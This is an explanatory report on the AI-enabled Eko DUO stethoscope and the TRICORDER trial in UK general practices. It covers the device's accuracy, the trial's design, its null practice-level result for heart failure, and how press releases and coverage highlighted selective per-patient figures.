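# Health-service plans for AI stethoscopes after the January 2026 Lancet trial

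## How GPs diagnose heart disease and what an AI stethoscope adds

An AI stethoscope is a digital stethoscope that records heart sounds and a short electrical trace of the heart, which software then checks for signs of disease. Researchers at Imperial College London have spent several years testing one model, the Eko DUO, made by the Californian company Eko Health. They hoped that general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors of the UK's National Health Service (NHS), could use it to find heart disease before it puts people in hospital. Early accuracy results were promising. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, then reported a randomised trial of the device in 205 UK general practices. Practices that received it did not diagnose measurably more heart failure than those that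 did not, although patients examined with it were more likely to be diagnosed. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Imperial's own account of the trial, attributed the lack of an overall increase mainly to doctors using the device inconsistently. The NHS then had to decide what to do next with the device.

### The conditions it checks for

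In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. Patients get breathless, tire easily and have swollen ankles. These symptoms all have many other causes, which is one reason GPs find the condition hard to spot. In the trial's protocol, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) report that 2% of adults have heart failure and that it costs the NHS more than £2 billion a year.

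Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat. A normal value is roughly 50% to 70%. In a patient with symptoms, 40% or less means heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, for which doctors have drugs that improve survival. This is also the only type of heart failure that the AI stethoscope can detect. An estimated 63% of the 920,000 people in England diagnosed with heart failure have this type (Fuat, *Heart failure*, 2026), so even a perfect device would leave more than a third of them unflagged.

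The device also checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and for valve disease, in which a heart valve narrows or leaks. Valve disease often produces a murmur, an extra sound between heartbeats that doctors already listen for with ordinary stethoscopes.

### From first symptoms to a specialist

In the NHS, a patient with breathlessness normally sees a GP first, and the GP controls access to most hospital tests. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues clinical guidelines and recommends technologies to the NHS. Its flow chart *Chronic heart failure* (2018) starts the route to diagnosis with the patient's history and a physical examination, which is when the GP uses a stethoscope. A GP who still suspects heart failure orders an NT-proBNP test, a blood test for a protein fragment that the heart releases when its walls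 are under strain.

The result determines how quickly the patient should be assessed. Under NICE's *Quality statement 2* (2011, updated 2023), a patient with more than 2,000 nanograms per litre should have an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) and see a specialist within two weeks of referral. For a level between 400 and 2,000, the limit is six weeks. Below 400, heart failure is unlikely and the GP looks for another explanation. *Natriuretic peptide testing and heart failure diagnosis in primary care*, a study of English GP records, supports using a low level to rule out heart failure. It also shows that the lower threshold in European guidelines misses fewer patients than NICE's but sends more people for scans.

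Kelshiker and colleagues state in the protocol that only 10% of patients complete this route on time. Some patients have to go to hospital even for the blood test, and access to echocardiograms varies a lot between areas.

Many others get their diagnosis only when they are already very ill. According to the protocol, doctors make 70–80% of new heart failure diagnoses after an emergency hospital admission, and much of the case for the AI stethoscope depends on that figure. It is probably too high for England as a whole. Lawson, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Health inequalities and trends in heart failure diagnosis in primary care*, analysed 412,173 new diagnoses in linked GP and hospital records. In 2015–19, 46.8% of diagnoses came during an unplanned admission, up from 33.9% in 2000–04. Jerjes, El-Osta and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Signals and Diagnostic Pathways Before Incident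 Heart Failure*, list other UK estimates of the share diagnosed in hospital: 79% in one English study, 68% in North West London and 51% in Tayside in Scotland. The estimates differ partly because the studies used different definitions. For example, Lawson and colleagues counted diagnoses from planned admissions and hospital clinics as outpatient diagnoses, while the 79% includes every diagnosis that first appeared in a hospital record. The true share of emergency diagnoses may therefore be closer to half than four-fifths, which is still a lot of people.

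Lawson and colleagues also found that two-thirds of the patients had a warning sign in their GP records in the five years before diagnosis, such as breathlessness, swollen ankles or a prescription for loop diuretics (tablets that clear excess fluid). By 2015–19 the median gap between the first recorded sign and the diagnosis was 35 months. Among the 80,824 patients from those years who had warning signs, 12.5% had a natriuretic peptide test (the family of blood tests that includes NT-proBNP) on record in the six months before diagnosis, and 52.3% had no test, scan or referral on record. Jerjes and colleagues caution against treating such gaps as proof of late diagnosis, because the first sign may have come from a different illness.

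The AI stethoscope could help with the missing blood tests. A GP orders the test only after suspecting heart failure, and a warning from the device could raise that suspicion. The device cannot shorten the queue for echocardiograms, and could lengthen it if it flags many people.

### What happens in the 15 seconds

The Eko DUO works as an ordinary stethoscope, with a microphone and two electrodes added to the part that touches the chest. An examination with the AI goes as follows:

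1. The GP opens Eko's app on a smartphone, which connects to the stethoscope by Bluetooth.
2. The GP holds the device against the upper left edge of the breastbone for 15 seconds. The microphone records the heart sounds while the electrodes record a single-lead electrocardiogram (ECG), an electrical trace from one angle. A standard hospital ECG has 12 leads.
3. The app shows the traces, and the phone sends the recording over the internet to remote servers. Neither the stethoscope nor the phone stores it.
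4. Three algorithms each return a yes or a no: one for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, one for atrial fibrillation and one for valve disease.

A yes for low ejection fraction is a reason to investigate. The patient still needs an echocardiogram before anyone can confirm heart failure.

A doctor can see atrial fibrillation on an ECG and hear a murmur, and so can check the software's results for both. For low ejection fraction, the Mayo Clinic in the United States trained a neural network on 35,970 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms to estimate from the ECG alone whether the heart was pumping weakly, then retrained it for single-lead traces. Nobody has identified exactly which features of the trace the network relies on, so a GP who doubts a positive result cannot check it by looking at the trace.

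The software has also changed. The version that researchers tested in London in 2021 used only the ECG to estimate ejection fraction. The current American product uses both ECG and heart sounds, according to its entry in the US device database, AccessGUDID's *ELEFT (Eko Low Ejection Fraction Tool)*. The entry limits the intended use to patients at risk of heart failure, such as people with diabetes or high blood pressure.

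### What regulatory clearance establishes

The stethoscope and its algorithms carry the UKCA mark, a British product-safety mark, as Class IIa medical devices. Class IIa means medium risk, according to the NHS guide for companies, *Regulation*. The class includes standard hearing aids and software whose output may help a doctor make a diagnosis. Companies cannot certify these devices themselves and need a certificate from an approved body, an organisation designated by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The body reviews the clinical and scientific data, the manufacturing and the company's quality controls. The test is whether devices are "acceptably safe to use and suitable for their intended purpose", in the words of the government guide *Medical devices*.

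Clearance therefore allows GPs to use the device on patients. A product can meet every requirement for the mark without evidence that practices using it find more disease than practices without it, or that it is worth the money.

### How accurate it is

Judging a test like this requires three measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A GP looking at a positive result most needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends directly on how common the disease is among the people tested.

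The accuracy figures that made the device well known in Britain come from *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence* (Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues, 2022). Between February and May 2021, the researchers recruited 1,050 adults at seven NHS sites in London. All were already attending for an echocardiogram, so the researchers could compare the software's result with a measured ejection fraction, usually from the same visit. The scans showed an ejection fraction of 40% or less in 105 patients (10%). Staff recorded at four places on each patient's chest and once with the patient's thumbs on the electrodes. The researchers then tested several ways of using the results.

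| Recordings used | Patients | With low ejection fraction | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left chest only | 979 | 99 | 84.8% | 69.5% | 24% |
| Chest and handheld, flagged if either was positive | 864 | 81 | 82.7% | 79.9% | 30% |
| Chest and handheld, combined in a statistical model | 346 | 37 | 91.9% | 80.2% | 35% |

*Artificial Intelligence tool could help GPs diagnose heart failure*, Imperial's announcement by Evans, reported 91% sensitivity and 80% specificity. These figures are for the statistical model, which the researchers built on 60% of the patients who had two usable recordings and tested on the remaining 346. It detected 34 of the 37 people in the test group who had a low ejection fraction. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 78.1% to 98.3%.

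GPs in the later trial took one recording, from the upper left chest, so the earlier study's single-recording figures are the better guide to what they could expect. Using recordings from that position, the software flagged 352 patients, but only 84 had a low ejection fraction, so about three in four alarms were false. Evans quotes the senior researcher, Nicholas Peters, as saying that GPs would be able to "reliably rule in or rule out heart failure" with the tool. The claim about ruling it in was too strong. The claim about ruling it out has better support, since only 15 of the 627 patients the software cleared had a low ejection fraction, though nine in ten of all patients in the study did not have one.

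Some of the false alarms were probably useful. The software flagged 43% of patients with an ejection fraction of 41–50%, which is below normal and can warrant further tests, compared with 26% of those in the normal range. The balance between missed cases and false alarms also depends partly on where someone sets the threshold, since the network produces a number between 0 and 1 and someone must decide what counts as positive. At a stricter threshold, the same chest recording gave a specificity of 86.5%, but sensitivity fell to 71.7%.

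In general practice the positive predictive value is likely to be lower, because fewer patients have the disease. Suppose 2% of the people a GP examines have a low ejection fraction, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 1,000 patients, the software would flag about 17 of the 20 who have it and about 299 of the 980 who do not, so only around 5% of positive results would be correct. The true share may be somewhat higher. Bachtiger and colleagues point out that people who come for heart scans are more likely to have the kind of abnormal ECG that triggers a false alarm, and GPs can choose to examine patients who are more likely to have the disease.

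Later American results are in the same range. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and Speranza-Sánchez, 2026) cites a study of 2,960 adults in which the software ranked a patient with a low ejection fraction above one without it 85% of the time, the same score as the single chest recording in London. For the version that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2024, AJMC's *FDA Approves First AI Tool for Earlier Heart Failure Detection* gives a sensitivity of 74.7%, meaning it would miss about one case in four, and a specificity of 77.5%, based on 3,456 patients.

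### Who decides whether the NHS uses it

No single body decides whether GPs use AI stethoscopes. The UK has more than 8,000 general practices, each with about 8,500 patients on average, and each practice has considerable freedom to choose the equipment in its consulting rooms. Clinicians can also buy their own. MedTech Spectrum's *Eko Health Launches AI Stethoscope Platform in the UK* reports that a newer Eko model, the CORE 500, is sold through the company's website and Amazon UK. Even in the trial, doctors used the device at their own discretion.

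In England, the integrated care board (ICB), the NHS body that plans and pays for local health services, is responsible for funding AI stethoscopes across its area. Each ICB belongs to an integrated care system, a partnership of local health and care organisations. In North West London, home to 2.8 million people, the system's cardiovascular executives approved a local guideline on how GPs should act on the AI's results before the trial's doctors used it. NICE expects integrated care systems to commission echocardiograms and specialist appointments within the two-week and six-week limits, so an area that buys the stethoscopes has to find capacity for the patients they flag.

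NICE influences care through its guidelines and its recommendations on technologies. Doctors have to take the guidelines into account but, according to NICE's *Chronic heart failure in adults* (2018), do not have to apply them. Kelshiker and colleagues designed TRICORDER to meet NICE's evidence standards for digital health products, with the stated aim of supporting a recommendation for purchase across the NHS. NHS England, the national body that oversees the ICBs and distributes their budgets, can help fund a technology centrally or include it in national plans.

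Wales runs its health service separately from England's, through local health boards that plan and provide care. Betsi Cadwaladr University Health Board, which covers 670,000 people in North Wales, took part in the trial and approved the guideline for its own area. Welsh boards do not have to follow a decision in England to buy or drop the device.

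## 2023 to 2025: the trial begins and wider use is announced

The 2021 accuracy study gave the NHS a rough measure of how often the software was right about people already booked for a heart scan, but nobody yet knew whether GPs would use the device, or whether more of their patients would get a diagnosis if they did. Nicholas Peters, the senior researcher, wanted the next study to answer both questions. Evans quotes him as saying that it would run in urban and rural practices across the UK "with a view to producing the evidence for NHS wide adoption".

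That study became TRICORDER, which a research ethics committee approved on 20 January 2023. According to the Health Research Authority's public summary, *TRICORDER*, the researchers wanted to know whether giving GPs the device would increase detection of heart failure, reduce the number of diagnoses made through emergency admission and save the NHS money. Kelshiker and colleagues designed the trial to NICE's evidence standards to inform decisions about buying the device.

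### How the trial worked

Kelshiker and colleagues randomised practices rather than patients, giving each practice an equal chance of receiving the stethoscopes or carrying on as before. They did so because the NHS organises its clinical, financial and data rules at practice level. The design also suits purchasing decisions, since a health service would buy the device for practices and have little control over which patients the GPs examined with it.

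Kelshiker and colleagues randomised 205 practices in north-west London and North Wales between 30 October 2023 and 22 May 2024. Many of the North Wales practices are rural. To take part, practices had to see adult patients face to face, be able to order the NT-proBNP blood test, and have adequate Wi-Fi or mobile data in their consulting rooms. The trial therefore excluded practices with poor connections, where the device would work worst because it depends on remote servers.

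Each practice in the device group received three to six stethoscopes and one training session, according to Kelshiker and colleagues in the trial's registration. Clinicians then decided for themselves when to use the device and on whom, with a regional guideline to help them act on the results. In the protocol, the researchers warned that setting no expectation of use might limit how long clinicians kept using the device. But it would also make the trial close to what would happen if the NHS simply bought the device and handed it out.

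The researchers had no direct contact with patients and planned to take the outcomes from diagnosis codes in health records. For north-west London they could use Discover-NOW, a secure database that links GP and hospital records with costs, and could add the AI's result for each patient. In North Wales only the clinical teams could open the records, so the researchers would get only totals for the area. Using diagnosis codes spared practices a lot of paperwork, but the codes lack detail. Clinicians rarely record which type of heart failure a patient has, so the researchers decided to count every type, even though the software is designed to detect only one.

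The trial had two main endpoints:

- the number of new heart failure diagnoses
- the ratio of diagnoses through hospital admission to diagnoses in the community

Secondary endpoints included new diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease, costs, the use of diagnostic tests and prescriptions of recommended drugs. For the main comparison, the researchers planned an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares all patients in the practices given the device with all patients in the other practices, whether or not anyone used it. Randomisation protects this comparison from bias, and purchasers need it because they pay for unused stethoscopes too.

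### How large an effect the researchers expected

Using records from north-west London, the researchers estimated that doctors would normally diagnose 0.62 new cases of heart failure per 1,000 patients a year. They calculated that 200 practices would give them a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.79, if one occurred. The protocol gives the rise as 22%, but it is 27% (22% is the difference as a share of the higher figure).

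The researchers also assumed that each practice would examine at least 60 eligible patients a year with a stethoscope. In an average practice of 8,500 patients, the target rise from 0.62 to 0.79 diagnoses per 1,000 means about 1.4 extra diagnoses a year, so roughly one in 40 of those examinations would have to lead to a diagnosis that the patient would not otherwise have received that year. That seems achievable for a device used on people with symptoms. However, the protocol also gives the target as a rise from about 17 to 22 diagnoses per practice. The two versions do not match, because 0.62 per 1,000 is only about five diagnoses a year in an average practice. Five extra diagnoses from 60 examinations would be one in 12, which is much harder to achieve.

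Counting every type of heart failure made a 27% rise in diagnoses even harder to reach. Fuat estimated that 63% of existing patients in England have the type the software can detect. If the same share applies to new diagnoses and the device has no effect on the other types, diagnoses of the detectable type would have to rise by more than 40% for the total to rise by 27%. The researchers did expect some increase in the other types, because clinicians who took part might start to find more heart failure of all types.

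The trial team also planned for low use. Six months after the first practice joined, a steering committee would review progress and treat an average of fewer than five recordings per practice a month, or 60 a year, as a problem. The committee could respond by repeating the training, providing newer hardware and software, linking the app to the electronic health record, or moving the stethoscopes to other practices. If the main endpoints still showed no meaningful difference after 12 months, it could stop the trial as futile.

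### Who paid, and what the manufacturer did

The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public research funder, paid for the project. O'Hare's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics*, Imperial's launch announcement, puts the award at £1.2 million. NHS Digital's *TRICORDER case study* gives £1.18 million, for a project running from January 2023 to August 2025.

Kelshiker and colleagues state that Eko Health had no part in designing or running the trial, analysing or interpreting the data, or reporting the results. The company took part in the publicity, however. O'Hare's article includes material from Eko and quotes its chief executive, Connor Landgraf, who called the trial a "deployment around the UK" of the company's technology.

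### The announcement in Madrid

Bachtiger (2025) presented the trial in a talk, *TRICORDER*, at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in Madrid. Radcliffe Cardiology's *ESC Congress 2025 Releases its Late-Breaking Scientific Programme* listed the talk in a late-morning session on Saturday 30 August.

The British press had reported the results by that evening. Newton (2025), in *AI stethoscope would help doctors pick up heart conditions within seconds*, reported that clinicians in 96 practices had examined 12,725 patients with the device. Over the following 12 months, these patients were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as the comparison patients. The ratios were 3.45 for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 for valve disease. All three ratios are for patients whom clinicians had chosen to examine with the device, so they do not measure the effect of supplying it to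 a practice.

The number of examinations works out at about 133 patients per practice, more than twice the 60 in the researchers' plans. Average use over the year was therefore not low by the trial's own standard, although it must have varied a great deal. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope detects three heart conditions in 15 seconds* (2025) reported that after 12 months, 70% of the practices given the device had stopped using it or used it infrequently. It also reported that two-thirds of the people flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or scan. The researchers advised GPs to use the device only on patients with symptoms, not for routine checks.

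The organisers of the publicity disclosed the weaknesses but, as far as the press coverage shows, left out the main result. Newton, Digital Health and Galvin (2025), in *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds*, do not give the intention-to-treat comparison, and neither does the manufacturer's press release (Eko Health, 2025). Readers could not have learned from these sources that practices with the device had not diagnosed significantly more heart failure than practices without it. Bachtiger may well have shown that result in the talk itself, but the public coverage does not confirm this, and the society offers the talk online only to people with its premium access.

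Eko Health came closest to a warning, putting the phrase "when used as intended" before its figures. A week later, Diagnostics World's *AI-Stethoscope Increases Cardiac Condition Diagnoses in Routine Care* (2025) omitted that qualification. The article described the trial's two main endpoints and then presented the three multiples as if they were the results for those endpoints. Other outlets made different mistakes. Galvin wrote that the study included 1.5 million patients with heart failure symptoms, but that was the number of people registered with the practices. Stabile (2025), in *Dangerous heart conditions detected in seconds with AI stethoscope*, told Fox News readers that the results had appeared in BMJ Journals, where the researchers had published only the protocol.

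Mike Lewis, the NIHR's scientific director for innovation, said the device "could be a real game-changer for patients". Sonya Babu-Narayan, clinical director of the British Heart Foundation, a charity that funds heart research, called it "an elegant example" of how to upgrade the stethoscope for the 21st century. Both organisations had supported the study, according to National Health Executive's *AI-enabled stethoscope can detect heart conditions in seconds*. Eko Health's press release attributes a nearly identical "elegant example" remark to Peters instead. Newton quotes Peters as saying that GP surgeries were already using the technology widely, which is hard to reconcile with the 70% figure.

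### The plan for Wales, south London and Sussex

Each report that mentioned the extension did so in one sentence. Newton, writing on the day of the talk, attributed the plan to the researchers and named the areas as Wales, south London and Sussex. Digital Health repeated the plan on 3 September without saying whose it was. Eko Health mentioned "plans to expand use" on 9 September. National Health Executive made the extension sound more definite, describing it as the next phase in those three areas. The reports share so many quotations and phrases that they probably drew on a common press release.

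None of them gives a budget, a number of practices or a start date, or names an ICB, a Welsh health board or a national body that had agreed to the plan. It is also unclear which part of Wales was meant. Practices in North Wales had already taken part in the trial, so "Wales" could have meant the practices there that had gone without the device, or other parts of the country. On this evidence, the extension was an intention of the research team that the manufacturer repeated, not an NHS commitment to buy anything.

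In July 2024 the British Heart Foundation announced five awards of between £100,000 and £300,000, including one for a project on AI stethoscopes (British Heart Foundation's *Healthcare innovation awards to drive transformative improvements for heart patients*). It is unclear whether that award was meant to fund the extension.

### Why the extension came before the paper

The device already had its UKCA mark and GPs could use it if they wanted to, so the researchers could put it in more practices before the trial's results were published. According to the Health Research Authority's summary, local NHS organisations had commissioned it for use in the trial.

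The research team also regarded part of the question as settled. In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues refer to "established confidence" that the technology worked, based on its accuracy in earlier studies. Someone with that confidence will see falling use as a reason to improve the training and software rather than to hold back wider use. But the trial was meant to test whether that accuracy would lead to more diagnoses in general practice.

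Some of the publicity had presented the trial as a roll-out from the start. O'Hare's headline at the launch used the words "rolled out", and in the article Bachtiger and Kelshiker described TRICORDER as "a system-wide implementation of Eko's clinically effective AI technology" that could save £2,400 per patient. By August 2024, NHS Digital was projecting savings of £100 million from nationwide use. In July 2025, NIHR Imperial BRC's *AI stethoscope to diagnose heart failure earlier* (2025) described the trial as the first use of AI across a whole sector of primary care. After two years of such publicity, an extension to three more areas would have looked like the natural next step.

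The researchers had already tried to start a further study, TRICORDER-PLUS, in which practices would use the stethoscope in a targeted screening programme for people at risk of heart failure. Imperial had a limited supply of devices to donate, so a lottery would give each interested practice a 50% chance of receiving them, and Imperial would evaluate the programme. A research ethics committee gave the proposal an unfavourable opinion on 9 April 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *TRICORDER-PLUS*. The public summary omits the committee's reasons and the practices' locations, so it is unclear whether TRICORDER-PLUS was the basis for the extension. Screening people because they are at risk also differs from the use the researchers recommended in Madrid, which was limited to patients with symptoms.

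If the researchers followed each practice for 12 months, they had the last of their data by late May 2025, in time for a congress in August. The trial's registry entry, as Patient.info reproduces it, gave an estimated completion date of 23 December 2025, almost four months after the announcement. The full paper came out in January 2026. Until then, anyone in the NHS considering the device had only the three multiples and a one-sentence plan to go on. Medcalf reported the lack of an overall increase near the top of Imperial's announcement of the paper, and did not mention Wales, south London or Sussex.

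## January 2026: what the Lancet trial found

The Lancet published the full TRICORDER paper at the end of January 2026, five months after the talk in Madrid. The first result in the abstract is the comparison between the two randomised groups, which the 2025 coverage had left out. Kelshiker and colleagues randomised 96 practices with 701,933 registered patients to receive the AI stethoscope, and 109 practices with 851,242 patients to carry on as usual. Over 12 months, 972 clinicians in the first group recorded 12,725 examinations with the device. The incidence rate ratio for heart failure (the rate of new diagnoses in practices with the device divided by the rate in the others) was 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.02. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so chance could explain the slightly lower rate of diagnosis in practices with the device.

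The researchers also found no difference on the other main endpoint, in either community or hospital diagnoses. The device did not significantly increase diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valve disease, according to reviews of the paper by Hinze (*Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*) and Zurlo (*Intelligenza artificiale e auscultazione cardiaca in Medicina Generale*, 2026), the second written for the Italian society of general practitioners.

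### How firm the main result is

The lack of a significant difference is not explained by the trial being too small, because the top of the confidence interval is a 2% increase and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 27% increase (the protocol says 22%, which was a miscalculation). Thomas Lumley, a professor of biostatistics at the University of Auckland, concludes in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that, at least for heart failure, the trial is evidence against a meaningful benefit from a doctor having the device.

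The interval is narrow partly because doctors in both groups diagnosed far more heart failure than the researchers had allowed for. Medcalf reports 1,342 new cases in the practices with the device (about 1.9 per 1,000 registered patients) and 1,984 in the others (about 2.3 per 1,000). Both rates are at least three times the 0.62 per 1,000 in the protocol. The protocol's other figure, about 17 diagnoses per practice, was close to the average of 18 in the practices without the device.

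Dividing one rate by the other using these counts gives 0.82, which is outside the confidence interval around the published ratio of 0.94. The most likely reason is the statistical model. In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues planned to include each practice as a random effect, which allows for some practices diagnosing more heart failure than others for reasons unrelated to the device. In a crude total, a practice with 20,000 patients has ten times the weight of one with 2,000. The model reduces that difference in weight, so a few large practices with many diagnoses in the comparison group could lower the crude ratio to 0.82 while changing the model's estimate much less. Follow-up time may also matter, because the paper counts diagnoses per patient-year and the crude calculation ignores patients who joined or left during the year. Age does not help to explain the discrepancy, because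 Hinze reports that patients in the practices with the device were on average a year older (44.5 against 43.5), which should have given those practices slightly more heart failure.

Chance and existing differences between the practices are more plausible explanations for the ratio of 0.94 than diagnoses missed because of the device. A negative result might falsely reassure a GP, but false reassurance alone would produce that ratio only if it led clinicians to miss about 86 cases, or one for every 148 examinations.

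### The patients whom GPs examined

The paper also includes the three multiples reported in the press in 2025, now with confidence intervals. They come from a per-protocol analysis, which in this trial compared patients examined with the AI stethoscope to similar patients in the practices without it.

| New diagnoses of | All patients: practices with the device against practices without | Examined patients against matched patients (95% confidence interval) |
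|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.94 (0.86–1.02) | 2.33 (1.28–4.26) |
| Atrial fibrillation | No significant difference | 3.45 (2.24–5.32) |
| Valve disease | No significant difference | 1.92 (1.09–3.40) |

To form the comparison group, the researchers started with patients who had seen a clinician face to face at least once. Lumley points out that these patients had not necessarily had anyone listen to their heart. *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, a commentary on the trial by Pillay, a physician, says the researchers then used propensity matching. A statistical model estimates from each patient's records how likely that patient was to be examined with the device. The researchers then pair each examined patient with someone from the other practices who had a similar estimated likelihood but was not examined with it.

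The analysis covered only about half of the examined patients, because the researchers could not link the rest to their health records. The lack of patient-level records from North Wales probably accounts for some of the unlinked patients.

Zurlo instead describes the analysis as limited to doctors who used the device consistently. Lumley's description is more likely to be right, because it agrees with that of Dannii Dougherty, head of clinical evidence at the National Heart Foundation of Australia. Hinze quotes Dougherty as saying that the examined patients had had "at least one" AI examination. If Lumley is right, the 2.33 figure applies to patients whom a clinician chose to examine, perhaps only once, and not to practices that use the device well.

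That choice is the main problem, because clinicians tend to listen to a patient's heart when they suspect heart disease, and such patients are more likely to get a diagnosis whatever stethoscope the clinician uses. Matching can correct only for characteristics in the records, such as age and blood pressure, and not for breathlessness that the clinician noticed but nobody coded.

A hypothetical example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose the software has no effect, and doctors diagnose heart failure within a year in 5% of patients with suspicious symptoms and 0.5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 examined patients, 400 have such symptoms, so 23 get a diagnosis. Among 1,000 matched patients, who came in for various reasons, 100 have such symptoms, so 9 or 10 get a diagnosis. Bias alone would produce a ratio of 2.4, slightly higher than the trial reported for heart failure.

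Some evidence suggests that GPs did select sicker patients. Florian Klinglmueller, a reader of Lumley's post, quotes the paper as saying that the examined patients were older and more likely to have high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. Matching should account for much of that, since all three are in the records. But patients who differ so clearly in their records probably also differ in ways that aren't recorded.

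Pillay also reports that five practices made 34% of all the recordings and that one practice made nearly a fifth. A practice that uses the device so much may also look unusually hard for heart disease, and may order more blood tests and scans for patients it is worried about. Matching individual patients does not remove that difference unless the matching also accounts for the practice.

A real effect is easiest to believe for atrial fibrillation. The device gives the clinician an immediate electrical trace, which might otherwise have required a separate appointment. The ratio for atrial fibrillation is also the largest of the three, and the lower bound of its interval is above 2. However, Lumley notes that a doctor can often detect the most important abnormal rhythm just by taking the patient's pulse. Dougherty adds that examined patients were diagnosed sooner. But one would also expect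 that if GPs examined patients they already suspected of having heart disease.

### Two in three warnings were wrong

Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) puts the positive predictive value for heart failure at about one in three. About two in three positive results were therefore false alarms, as Euronews (2025) and others had reported from Madrid. The predictive value is higher than the 24% for a single chest recording in 2021 and far higher than the roughly 5% expected if GPs had examined a cross-section of adults.

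The figure probably understates the share of false alarms, though. If the software was as accurate as in 2021, about 15% of the examined patients must have had a low ejection fraction for a third of the warnings to be right. That would be some 1,900 people, more than the total number of new heart failure diagnoses in the 96 practices. Some may already have had a diagnosis, but the more likely explanation is that the figure covers only flagged patients who were then tested, and GPs would have ordered tests mainly for people they were already worried about. Among everyone flagged, the share of false alarms could be higher.

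The AI stethoscope may also have missed many cases. Klinglmueller reads the paper as giving it a sensitivity of between 20% and 40% and a specificity above 90%, but could not find how the researchers had established who really had the disease. If they used diagnosis codes for every type of heart failure, the low sensitivity would partly reflect cases the software does not look for. It looks for a type that makes up about 63% of existing cases, so even with the 85% sensitivity of the 2021 study it would catch only about 53% of the total. A sensitivity of 20–40% would still be well below that.

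### Does low use explain the result?

The figures partly support Imperial's explanation that clinicians used the stethoscopes inconsistently. Clinicians examined at most 1.8% of their practices' registered patients with them, a figure that assumes no one was examined twice. The main comparison also included the other 98%, who could not benefit directly.

A 22% rise on 1,342 diagnoses would have required about 295 extra ones, or 2.3 for every 100 examinations with the device. The correct figure of 27% would have required about 362, or 2.8 per 100. Both rates are much higher than the rate in EAGLE, an American trial of software that checks ordinary ECGs for a low ejection fraction. According to *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, EAGLE randomised 120 primary care teams with 22,641 patients. Doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1%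 of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the other, which is one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. At that rate, 12,725 examinations would yield about 64 extra diagnoses and raise the total by 5%. TRICORDER's practices would have needed about 59,000 examinations to reach 22%, more than four times as many as they did.

So a device that helped the patients examined with it could easily have failed to produce the increase the researchers were looking for. Lower-than-expected use is a weaker explanation, since the practices averaged more than twice the planned 60 examinations and would still have averaged about 92 without the five busiest. If 12,725 examinations were too few to show an effect, the roughly 6,000 in the plan would also have been too few. The researchers' larger error was expecting too many extra diagnoses from each examination.

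The averages include many practices that barely used the device. The 972 users averaged about 13 recordings each over the year. According to Pillay, nearly 40% of practices had stopped using the device by the twelfth month, which is consistent with Digital Health's figure of 70% that had stopped or used it infrequently. Steadier use in those practices would have meant more examinations. But low use cannot fully explain the ratio of 0.94, because diluting a real benefit would bring the ratio down towards 1, not below it. Chance or some difference between the practices must account for the rest.

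Attributing the whole difference between the two groups of practices to the examinations gives another estimate of the effect on examined patients, one that keeps the comparison randomised. The best estimate is then no benefit. At the top of the confidence interval, a 2% increase, the device would have produced about 26 extra diagnoses, or one for every 490 examinations.

The confidence interval for the 2.33 runs from 1.28 to 4.26, which is so wide that the figure may rest on very few cases. Roughly the same interval would result from 35 diagnoses among the examined patients and 15 among the matched ones. With about 6,400 patients on each side, that would be one extra diagnosis for every 320 examinations. Scaled up to all 12,725, it would be about 40 extra diagnoses and a 3% rise in the total. That is only just outside the interval for the main result, so on these numbers the two findings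 are nearly compatible.

But the real counts were probably higher. Fifteen diagnoses among 6,400 people is about the average rate for all registered patients, and the matched patients should have been older and less healthy than average. An analysis that allows for differences between practices also needs more cases to reach the same precision. If doctors diagnosed heart failure in 5 per 1,000 of the matched patients, a true ratio of 2.33 would mean about 85 extra diagnoses and a rise of nearly 7% across the practices. The main result makes a rise that large unlikely. The device may still help the patients GPs choose to examine, but at least part of the 2.33 ratio probably reflects how GPs choose those patients.

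### How people read the result

The accounts published in early 2026 mostly agree on the numbers but lead with different ones. Lumley credits Kelshiker and colleagues and The Lancet for leading with the randomised comparison in the paper, but gives the journal much less credit for promoting the study as showing "promise for improving diagnosis". Imperial used the same headline. NIHR Imperial BRC's headline, *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, is more favourable still, though the article reports the lack of an overall increase. Both Imperial articles say that examined patients had "nearly twice" as many heart failure diagnoses, which is closer to the ratio for valve disease than to the 2.33 for heart failure.

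*The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), a press release from the manufacturer, Eko Health, leaves out the main result, which is that practices given the device found no more heart failure than the others. It gives the three multiples and calls the trial one of the largest randomised evaluations of its kind, without saying that the multiples do not come from the randomised comparison. It does state plainly that they apply to patients who received an AI examination. The release also quotes Peters as saying the findings affirm that AI can "improve population-level outcomes". The trial measured one such outcome, the rate of diagnosis across whole practices, and found no improvement.

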